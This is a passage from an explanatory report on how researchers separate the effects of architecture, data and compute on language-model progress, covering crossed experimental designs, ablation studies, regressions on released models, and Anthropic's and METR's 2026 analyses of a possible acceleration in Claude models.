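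*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard procedure for such comparisons, designed for a public platform where researchers submit new architectures for review. The new architecture and the one it is compared with are trained on the same text at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. In the fuller versions, researchers train four to six sizes of model at each budget, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that all use the same compute. They then fit a scaling law to the losses. In a second phase, they train models with about 1 billion weights on 150 billion tokens to check that the gain persists with much longer training.

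Wang and colleagues tried the procedure on two existing architectures. The fitted laws predicted losses to within 0.5% for four larger runs, which used two to ten times the compute of the largest fitted run. The predictions were about 1% too high on average for one of the billion-weight models, which trained on about 13 times as many tokens per weight as the fitted runs of that size. That error is enough to hide a modest architectural gain, so for runs this far outside the fitted range, the researcher has to train both architectures and compare them directly.

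Chen and colleagues designed their study of looped models so that each comparison changed one thing. Their standard transformer and their version with a boundary operator have the same number of weights and use the same compute, so they differ only in the operator. To isolate weight sharing, they compared two models that both run a block of layers twice, one using the same weights for both passes and the other using a separate set for each.

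### Crossing architecture with scale

When a new model differs from its predecessor in both architecture and scale, a researcher needs two more models to separate the effects, one with the old architecture at the new scale and one with the new architecture at the old scale. The four models form a *crossed design*. For example, the large models might use 100 times as much compute as the small ones.

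| Loss | Small | Large | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 3.00 | 2.40 | −0.60 |
| New architecture | 2.94 | 2.28 | −0.66 |
| Effect of architecture | −0.06 | −0.12 | |

Loss falls by 0.72 from the small old model to the large new one. Scale alone accounts for 0.60 and architecture alone for 0.06. The remaining 0.06 is the *interaction*, the extra gain from changing both. Someone with only those two models could measure the total drop but couldn't divide it into these three parts.

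The size of the interaction also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose the loss floor is 1.80. The reducible losses at the small and large scales are then 1.20 and 0.60 for the old architecture, and 1.14 and 0.48 for the new one. The new architecture's reducible loss is 5% lower at the small scale and 20% lower at the large one, which gives compute-equivalent gains of 1.4 and 4.4. A constant gain in compute produces a gap in loss that shrinks with scale, so it is safer to calculate the interaction from the logarithm of the reducible loss, or in compute multiples.

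### What spoils the comparison

Unequal tuning is probably the most common fault. The best evidence concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care, and no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast. Many earlier claims relied on a weak baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, works best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW.

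Poor tuning can also hide a real improvement. When Chen and colleagues trained their boundary-operator models with the standard transformer's settings, the gain in exponent disappeared.

Tuning can even change how an advantage seems to depend on scale. Wen and colleagues found that the lead of the fastest optimizers, including one called Muon, shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Chen and colleagues cite other work in which Muon kept a 40% advantage at every scale once the researchers adjusted its settings correctly for model size. A method's advantage may therefore appear to change with scale because its settings were not adjusted correctly for each model size.

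Careful tuning takes a lot of compute. For a model with one billion weights, Wang and colleagues used 1.6 × 10²² FLOP to search for good settings, about eleven times as much as one full training run. Their procedure lets researchers reuse the baseline's settings when the architectural change is small, which saves compute but favours the baseline.

Comparing models before training ends is another mistake. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and both Wen's and Wang's teams found that rankings can reverse as it falls. In one of Wang's experiments, runs with low learning rates were ahead for much of training, but a run with a higher rate finished with the lowest loss.

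The crossed design especially needs multiple seeds because the interaction is a difference between two differences, so it contains the random variation of all four models. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation *s* and the researcher trains *n* seeds of each model, the interaction's standard error is 2s/√n. If *s* is 0.02, one seed per model gives a standard error of 0.04, and an interaction of 0.06 could easily be chance. Four seeds per model reduce the standard error to 0.02.

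Loss per token can't be compared between models that use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and another into 800. Two models that predict the passage equally well could then have losses of 2.00 and 2.50 per token. Researchers can use one tokenizer throughout or measure loss per byte of text.

Matching models by their number of weights doesn't equalize their compute, because a looped model uses more compute per weight than an ordinary one and a mixture-of-experts model uses less. Wang and colleagues therefore measure a model's size in training FLOP per token.

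Finally, the range of scales may be too narrow to measure an exponent. Suppose a researcher estimates each architecture's exponent from a small run and a large one, and each reducible loss has a random error of *e*, as a fraction. If the large runs use *R* times the compute of the small ones, the standard error of the difference between the exponents is 2e/ln R. With *e* at 0.5%, the results are:

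| Range of compute | Standard error of the difference in exponents |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.0043 |
| 100-fold | 0.0022 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.0011 |

On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a 2% rise in the exponent is a change of 0.0036. It would be undetectable over a tenfold range, doubtful over a hundredfold range and fairly clear over a 10,000-fold range. Adding runs between the two ends of the range reduces the error somewhat.

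### Reverting innovations one at a time

In an ablation, a researcher starts with a finished model, removes or reverts one component, and measures how much worse the model becomes. A 2024 statistical study of published models estimated that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to investigate that estimate.

Researchers started with a modern transformer that had 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and tried at least three learning rates for each variant. They then compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

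| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each sublayer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

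Normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens, and an activation function is the nonlinear step inside a layer.

Multiplying the gains from separate ablations overstates their combined effect. The retro transformer reverts four components at once, and multiplying their separate gains implies that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole step from LSTM to modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. An ablation tends to exaggerate what a component contributed historically, because the rest of the model was designed to work with the newer part.

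Some innovations have roughly independent effects. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding layers partway through training helped about as much with the boundary operator as without it.

Gundlach's ablations explained less than a tenfold gain in total. The researchers estimated from published results that innovations they hadn't tested, such as mixture-of-experts models, added another gain of less than tenfold. Multiplied together, the two come to less than a 100-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

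They concluded that much of the missing gain depends on scale, because in their scaling experiments the LSTM fell further behind as compute grew. Ablations on a tiny model can't detect a gain that appears only with more compute.

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting Kaplan's advice on model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to work out the loss of a model with the size and data that Kaplan recommended. They then calculated how much compute would be needed to match that loss with the best split between model size and data. The values in the middle column below are calculated from their formula, which uses the original Chinchilla constants, and those in the last column use the refitted constants.

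| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain, original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 8 |

Following Kaplan's advice did almost no harm at the scales his team had studied but substantial harm far above them. A gain can therefore grow with compute even when the architecture stays the same. The size of the gain in this case is uncertain, since refitting the constants reduces it by more than half at 10²⁴ FLOP.

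In a 2026 conference abstract, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain by 2023 at 6,930-fold and attributed close to 90% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent innovations. Their revised estimate of the total is 3,360-fold. Both estimates leave part of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

### How far to trust the result

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that scale matters but objects to extrapolating from the LSTM runs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, to budgets of up to 10²³ FLOP. Ho also notes that the experiments leave out better data and post-training.

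Tuning is another weakness. Gundlach and colleagues first trained their LSTM with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and was standard for LSTMs. Removing it lowered the loss of one model from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same reduction through scale would take about eight times as much compute, a difference as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the transformer at the smallest scale. They found and fixed this problem, but a similar one that affects only larger LSTMs would make the transformer's advantage appear to grow faster than it does.

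The comparison may also be biased in the opposite direction. The passages were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, so longer passages might have widened the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier studies with differing results. In a 2021 study of speech models, transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs, but a 2022 study found little difference between transformers and LSTM–transformer mixtures. The transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, but any estimate of its size at 2023 compute budgets is close to a guess.

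Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach's team may even have understated the role of scale, because they assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models. It cites the sevenfold figure from *Towards Greater Leverage* and another study's estimate of a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain rises with compute.

Forethought also calculates how much algorithms would have improved if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. On Gundlach's original figures, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the budgets developers actually used, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. At the fixed budget, they became only 155 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months.

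### Why the credit cannot always be divided

If an architecture helps mainly at large scale, there may be no single correct way to divide a gain between architecture and compute. In the invented table, an analyst who enlarges the old model first and then changes its architecture credits 0.60 to scale and 0.12 to architecture. Changing the architecture first gives 0.66 to scale and 0.06 to architecture, which is equally correct. Splitting the interaction evenly gives 0.63 and 0.09, but no experiment can test that convention.

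The disagreement is greater in compute multiples. The small old model would need about 440 times as much compute to match the large new one. Counting scale first splits this into a factor of 100 for scale and 4.4 for architecture, while counting architecture first gives 1.4 for architecture and 313 for scale. An architecture with no advantage at the small scale would get either no credit or a great deal, depending on the order.

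Researchers often assume that capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so they divide capability by compute and call the result algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while compute exceeds their quality, with both measured in the same invented units. With compute at 10, improving the algorithms from 4 to 8 doubles capability from 40 to 80, but improving them from 10 to 20 leaves capability at 100 until someone adds compute.

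The same paper suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up compute. If so, retraining old architectures measures how useful the discovered algorithms are at each scale, but it can't show which algorithms researchers would have found if compute had stayed flat.

More specific questions still have definite answers. In the invented example, going back to the old architecture at the large scale would reduce the gain by 0.12, and giving up the extra compute while keeping the new architecture would reduce it by 0.66. These add up to more than the total gain of 0.72 because both include the interaction. Gundlach and colleagues recommend describing an innovation by a function *f* such that the old algorithm with compute *C* performs as well as the new one with C/f(C). A single figure such as "four times as efficient" is the value of *f* at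 one scale, and it is meaningful only if both the scale and the old algorithm are specified.

### Crossing model recipes with data

Architecture can also interact with data, which Gundlach's experiments held fixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, paired each of seven model recipes with each of seven collections of training text, using one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differed in optimizer and learning rate as well as architecture. Because the training text varied, the researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss.

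With 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer recipes gave 3.7. The study describes the two effects as mostly independent. An additive fit, with one effect for the recipe and one for the data, explained 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations, each trained with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The researchers trained only one seed per combination, so the other 12% can't be separated into noise and interaction between recipe and data.

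Gains that are independent when measured in points may still overlap when measured in compute. If the two gains multiplied, the newest recipe and data together would be worth about 44 times the compute. The study's joint estimate is only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, so the gains seem to overlap considerably, though data still contributed more than the recipe did.

That ranking may not hold at larger scales. The study notes that small models benefit most from carefully filtered text, while many changes to the model were valuable because they kept very large runs stable, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering eventually becomes harmful as compute grows. The twelvefold gain from data also can't account for the progress Gundlach leaves unexplained, because one study measures benchmark scores and the other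 measures loss.

### What retraining cannot reach

Outside researchers cannot train several models at frontier scale to compare their curves. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about 200,000 times the largest budget in *ArchSpace*'s fits. Chen and colleagues project that their best variant's gain will rise from 1.8 at the compute of their largest run to 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2.7 figure assumes that both curves stay straight over that 8,000-fold increase in compute.

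Post-training is hard to study this way even at small scale. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight post-training algorithms at four model sizes, up to 7 billion weights, in about 240 runs. The ranking of the algorithms changed with model size. Differences in scale changed results by about 50 percentage points, the type of training by about 10, and the loss function by about 1. But one reinforcement-learning method needed too much hardware to run at the two largest sizes, so the study couldn't measure how that method interacts with scale.

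Forethought gives further reasons why nobody has a clean curve for reinforcement learning. A model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, so the method may hardly work below a certain scale. Reinforcement learning also comes after several other stages of training, and the experimenter would have to match each one. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may be that models get better at unfamiliar tasks, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

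The remaining obstacle is that companies keep details of how they build their models secret. Wang and colleagues point out that companies releasing new architectures rarely report which ideas they tried and abandoned, or why. When a company also keeps the architecture and training data secret, outsiders can't retrain the model. For most leading models, only the company that built the model can run the crossed design.

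## Estimating the cause from released models

Outsiders can still compare models that companies have released. For each one they need a score, a release date and an estimate of training compute. A regression on many such models can estimate how much of the improvement came from compute, and it attributes the rest to better methods. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because released models can differ in several ways at once.

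### A scaling law with a term for time

The best-known regression is in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study behind the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach's team later tried to explain. The researchers started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better methods make each weight and each training token count for more every year:

L = E + A/(N · e^(g·t))^α + B/(D · e^(h·t))^β

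Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the yearly rates of improvement for weights and data. A new model with *N* weights performs like an old one with N · e^(g·t) weights. The researchers left the floor *E* out of their main version because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

Compute is roughly 6ND, so the two rates add, and the effective value of a fixed amount of compute doubles every ln 2/(g + h) years. For example, if effective weights doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

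The researchers collected results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had full details for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each with a measured loss on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They tried around 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to about 6.

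The study divided the credit between compute and methods in two ways. The first compares their growth from 2014 to 2023. Methods improved by a factor of 22,000 and physical compute grew by a factor of about a million, so compute accounts for 58% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The second uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. The table shows some of the results, as shares of the fall in perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss).

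| From | To | More weights and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 67% | 33% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Overall, the researchers credited 60–95% of the improvement to scale. The logarithmic split from the same study gives methods a larger share than most of these comparisons do, so a claim that "most progress comes from compute" needs to state its unit and which two models it compares.

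The same regression can estimate the effect of one architecture. The researchers allowed transformers' loss to be lower by a constant percentage and compared 103 transformers with 127 other models. The estimated reduction was 4.6%, which is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute because the fitted curve is so flat. The interval for that multiple, 3.3 to 45.7, can show that the transformer helped but is too wide to determine whether the effect was small or very large.

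### Newer estimates

The 8.4-month figure describes pre-training up to 2023. Researchers still use it, for example as one of four estimates of efficiency progress in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), but most later estimates from released models show faster progress. In the latest overall judgement, written for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers on the 2024 study, said the compute needed for a given capability was probably falling about tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

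The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of capability, MIRI selected the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a line to show how fast that minimum fell. A weighted average of the slopes was 60-fold per year, while the median was 16-fold.

Lines of this kind often rest on a handful of models. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the rate of progress in image recognition depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, and for 80% every 6.7 months, but for 88%, close to the best at the time, it halved every 0.67 months. Ho gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the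 training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

Estimates that hold more factors fixed are much lower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size. The retraining study that crossed model recipes with data found almost the same rate at small scale, 1.57-fold, for recipes and data combined. Some of the gap between 1.6 and 10 must come from gains that these measurements leave out, such as post-training and methods that help only in large runs. The rest may come from a weakness in the regressions.

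### Many splits fit the same data

Compute and methods have improved together, so released models give a much better estimate of their combined effect than of their separate effects. In the earlier illustration, the best score rises by 14 points and training compute grows fivefold each year. If a tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points, compute accounts for 0.7*b* of the 14 points and better methods account for the rest.

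| Points per tenfold compute | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Implied gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 126-fold |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 5-fold |
| 15 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.7-fold |
| 20 | 14 | 0 | none |

If every model lies exactly on both trends, all four rows fit perfectly, and more models of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Solving it requires models with unusually high or low compute for their date.

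Those models may be unusual for a reason, however. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 regression gives every developer the same quality of methods at any given date. In reality some developers are ahead, and they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. In a simplified version with data as the only resource, the true relationship is

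ln L = ln B − β · ln D − c · t − β · ε

where *c* measures the yearly effect of better methods and ε is a developer's lead over others at the same date. The regression leaves out ε. Its estimate of progress is c/β, so the answer depends on whether developers with better methods use more data or less.

The company with the most data may also have the best engineers, in which case the regression attributes some of the effect of their skill to data and underestimates progress. But a company with better methods can take the lead with a modest amount of data and may see no need for more. The regression then underestimates the benefit of data and overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, which used the real dates and dataset sizes, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when ε and the logarithm of *D* had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

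β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 regression. Whitfill suggests that, on a first pass, progress could be overstated ninefold. The full correction seems too large, because it would leave efficiency growing by about 12% a year, well below the 57% measured in the retraining study even at small scale. The regression also left out the loss floor, and that omission alone makes a fitted exponent smaller. Still, Ho called the criticism potentially devastating.

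*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by using its comparison of Llama models, which holds the training recipe fixed. The researchers fitted

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

to each Llama generation to get the slope *k*, then tracked how *b* rose over time among the leading models. The average *k* was 0.168 and *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the required compute fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

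| Family | Slope *k* | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Each family has only four models. The researchers distrusted the result from Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it. Using a single *k* also assumes that no method helps more at larger scale, but Gundlach's experiments suggest that such methods are important.

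Even a correct split would reveal little about architecture, because "methods" here means everything except compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares it to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more labour or capital. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading for this reason. Ho agrees that data probably explains a lot of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs hardly seem different enough to explain that. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs can produce some of the remaining gain. DistilBERT, which was trained this way on BERT's outputs, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute.

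### Comparing families of models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) included the differences between developers in their statistical model. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation. The first component was close to an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly code. Together the three explained about 97%.

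Each model *m* therefore has a short list of capabilities, S_m, in place of eight scores. Two equations connect these capabilities to compute and to performance on a harder task:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

*C_m* is the model's training compute and *E_m* is its error rate on the harder task. The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to the family *f*, so one family can turn compute into capability more efficiently than another, while β and α are the same for every family. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. The second equation doesn't include *C_m*, so it can be used for models whose compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

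A trend line fitted to a model's own family is a better baseline than one fitted to all models. Suppose family P scores 40 with 10²² FLOP and 50 with 10²³, and family Q scores 48 and 58. A new member of Q that scores 68 with 10²⁴ FLOP is 8 points above P's line but exactly on Q's. Its developer has scaled up a recipe that was already efficient. If the new model scored 75, something besides scale would probably have changed since its predecessors.

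The comparison requires several models with the same recipe and known compute, which leading companies rarely provide. A family's efficiency also depends on its data and training, not only its architecture. The 21 families included Phi, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text, and StarCoder, which was trained on code, so a difference between two families' lines can easily come from data.

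### A limit on scores for a given amount of compute

Average scores mix good and bad post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked instead how high a model can score if its developer does post-training well. They used about 5,000 existing results for open models and tested another 2,400 models themselves, with releases from 2022 to March 2026. For each of six benchmarks they fitted an S-shaped upper limit:

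limit = y₀ + H · σ(a + b · log₁₀ C)

*C* is the compute used to pre-train the base model, y₀ is the lowest value the limit can take, and *H* is the height of the rise. The researchers chose the constants so that about 98% of models fall on or below the curve, by penalising a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. They did not use the highest scores, because freak results are common.

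To test whether the limits moved, they divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted each limit to one period and checked it on the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Limit at 10²⁴ FLOP | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied hard tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across subjects | 56% | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42% | Stable |
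| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Rose somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition problems | 54% | Rose |

"Stable" means the share of new models under the old limit was within 2 percentage points of 98%. That standard is looser than it sounds, because the share above the limit could double from 2% to 4% and the limit would still count as stable. But the researchers' own tests of newer models support the result. Up to March 2026, the old limits still held on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again in MATH Level 5.

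If a new model scores higher than its predecessors but stays under the old limit for its compute, scale is enough to explain the score. If many new models exceed the old limit, something other than pre-training compute has improved. A single model above the limit is weak evidence, since one in fifty should exceed it even without such an improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that a new architecture and a new training recipe would both raise the limit, so the method cannot distinguish them.

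A generally better architecture should raise the limits on most benchmarks, but the limit for mathematics rose far more than the rest. Models without post-training were furthest below the limit in mathematics and instruction-following, and already close to it on MMLU-Pro. Better post-training is therefore the more likely cause. Some of the gain from post-training could still come from scale, because *C* does not include compute spent on reinforcement learning.

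Comparing models by size instead of training compute would show a large gain on MMLU-Pro, even though the limit for a given amount of compute was stable. For models with 13 billion weights, the attainable score rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates, and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5. Developers now train small models on far more text, which probably explains much of the difference between the size and compute results. A 13-billion-weight model uses 7.8 × 10²² FLOP when trained on 1 trillion tokens and fifteen times as much when trained on 15 trillion.

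The rise in mathematics might also come from leaked test questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for this among frontier models using AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Only models released after that could have trained on its questions. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older test, and checked whether the later models did better than predicted. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. This check would miss modest contamination or a few badly contaminated models. Even a clear difference would not have established contamination, since newer models may really have improved more on hard problems than on easier ones.

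### Guessing the architecture from a few scores

Models normally score unevenly across tasks, so doing unusually well on one kind of task doesn't by itself show that a model has a new architecture. Some architectures are better at certain tasks, such as state tracking, but training can also produce uneven scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers took this as weak evidence of what each company had trained for. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported a similar contrast. GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering,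 164 to 167.

The most prominent guess of 2026 was that Claude Mythos Preview, whose architecture Anthropic has not published, might be a looped transformer. Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos vs Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4* (2026) traces this guess to a tweet of 12 April, which based it on the model's results on GraphWalks. In this benchmark, a model is given a very long description of a network of points and must carry out a breadth-first search, which finds all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Each pass through a looped block could in principle do one round of the search. A looped transformer can simulate the whole algorithm if it has extra attention heads that read the network's connections directly.

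Wang (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Model to ‘Think’?*, calls the idea speculation but considers it consistent with the jump from 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 80% for Mythos. The size of the jump is uncertain. Wang's figures are for the longest inputs, up to a million tokens. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* leaderboard, which covers inputs above 128,000 tokens, also lists Mythos at 80% but lists Opus 4.6 at 61.5%. That would reduce the jump from about 41 points to 18.5.

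Other explanations fit at least as well. Mythos may be better at finding information in very long inputs, which the task requires of any architecture. It may have written out the search step by step, as an ordinary transformer can. Anthropic may have trained it on similar problems, which are easy to produce because a computer can generate any number of networks and check the answers. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues more generally that models are good at whatever has plentiful, high-quality training data. Mythos was also above the trend overall, possibly because of an unusually large training run, so a high score on one more test doesn't need a separate explanation.

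Choosing the benchmark after seeing the scores weakens the evidence further, just as choosing a breakpoint after seeing the data does. Even if the benchmark was chosen in advance, the strength of the evidence depends on how often models without looping would show the same jump in score. If one frontier model in ten were looped, and looped models had a 60% chance of such a jump while ordinary models had a 30% chance, seeing the jump would raise the probability of looping from 10% to only 18%.

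Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) describes OpenMythos, a project that coded the supposed design, as offering a falsifiable hypothesis. OpenMythos states that it relies only on public research and speculation and has no connection to Anthropic, so training its network could show what a looped model can do but not what Anthropic built.

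Outsiders could run a more informative test by keeping the input length fixed, increasing the number of rounds in the search, and requiring an immediate answer with no written reasoning. If Mythos's lead grew with the number of rounds, it would probably be doing more sequential computation inside the network, through either looping or more layers. If its lead grew only with input length, better handling of long texts would be the more likely explanation. Until someone reports such a result or Anthropic publishes the design, the GraphWalks score gives little reason to believe that Mythos is looped.

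## Anthropic's models in 2026: from one high score to a faster trend

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic reported that the model was above the trend of the company's earlier models. In November, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the old rate. By then the evidence for a change of slope came from several models instead of one, but researchers still disagreed about the cause.

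### One model above the line

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The company applied Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the external ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

To look for a break, Anthropic took each of its models at its best setting, kept those that had set a new company record, and fitted a line with two straight segments. It tried the breakpoint at each of the three preceding models, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

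Anthropic later gave a simpler figure. A straight line through its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it, or five months ahead.

The 5.8-point lead helps explain why the slope ratio varies so much. If the breakpoint is a model that lay on the trend line and came out two months before Mythos Preview, the whole lead was gained in two months. The later slope is then 13.6 + 5.8 × 6, or about 48 points a year, and the ratio is 3.6. If that model came out six months before Mythos Preview, the slope is 25 and the ratio is 1.9. A ratio of 4.3 is therefore a poor forecast of Anthropic's future progress, because the ratio depends mainly on how recently the previous model came out.

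On the public index, a model had to be 2.5 months ahead of the trend to fall outside the simple 95% interval, and 4.7 months ahead to fall outside Epoch's wider 90% band. Mythos Preview is outside both, but only barely outside the wider one. A line fitted to eight models should also have a wider band than one fitted to thirteen.

Anthropic also tested how fragile the result was. Removing groups of benchmarks or models left the slope ratio fairly stable. The company then refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first comes out. This is a good check because the newest model's score is always the least certain, but the system card doesn't report the outcome.

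Anthropic estimated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The bars for Mythos Preview were large because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure it well, but they are probably still too small. The samples share most of their benchmarks, so they give similar results. For a simple average, the spread across such samples is only half the true standard error. Resampling also can't reveal a bias in the whole collection, and Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

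METR's time horizon could not show whether Mythos Preview broke from the trend. METR put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate an ordinary successor would reach about 19 hours two months later. The measurement is compatible with either no break or a large one, since the interval covers about eight months of progress at that rate.

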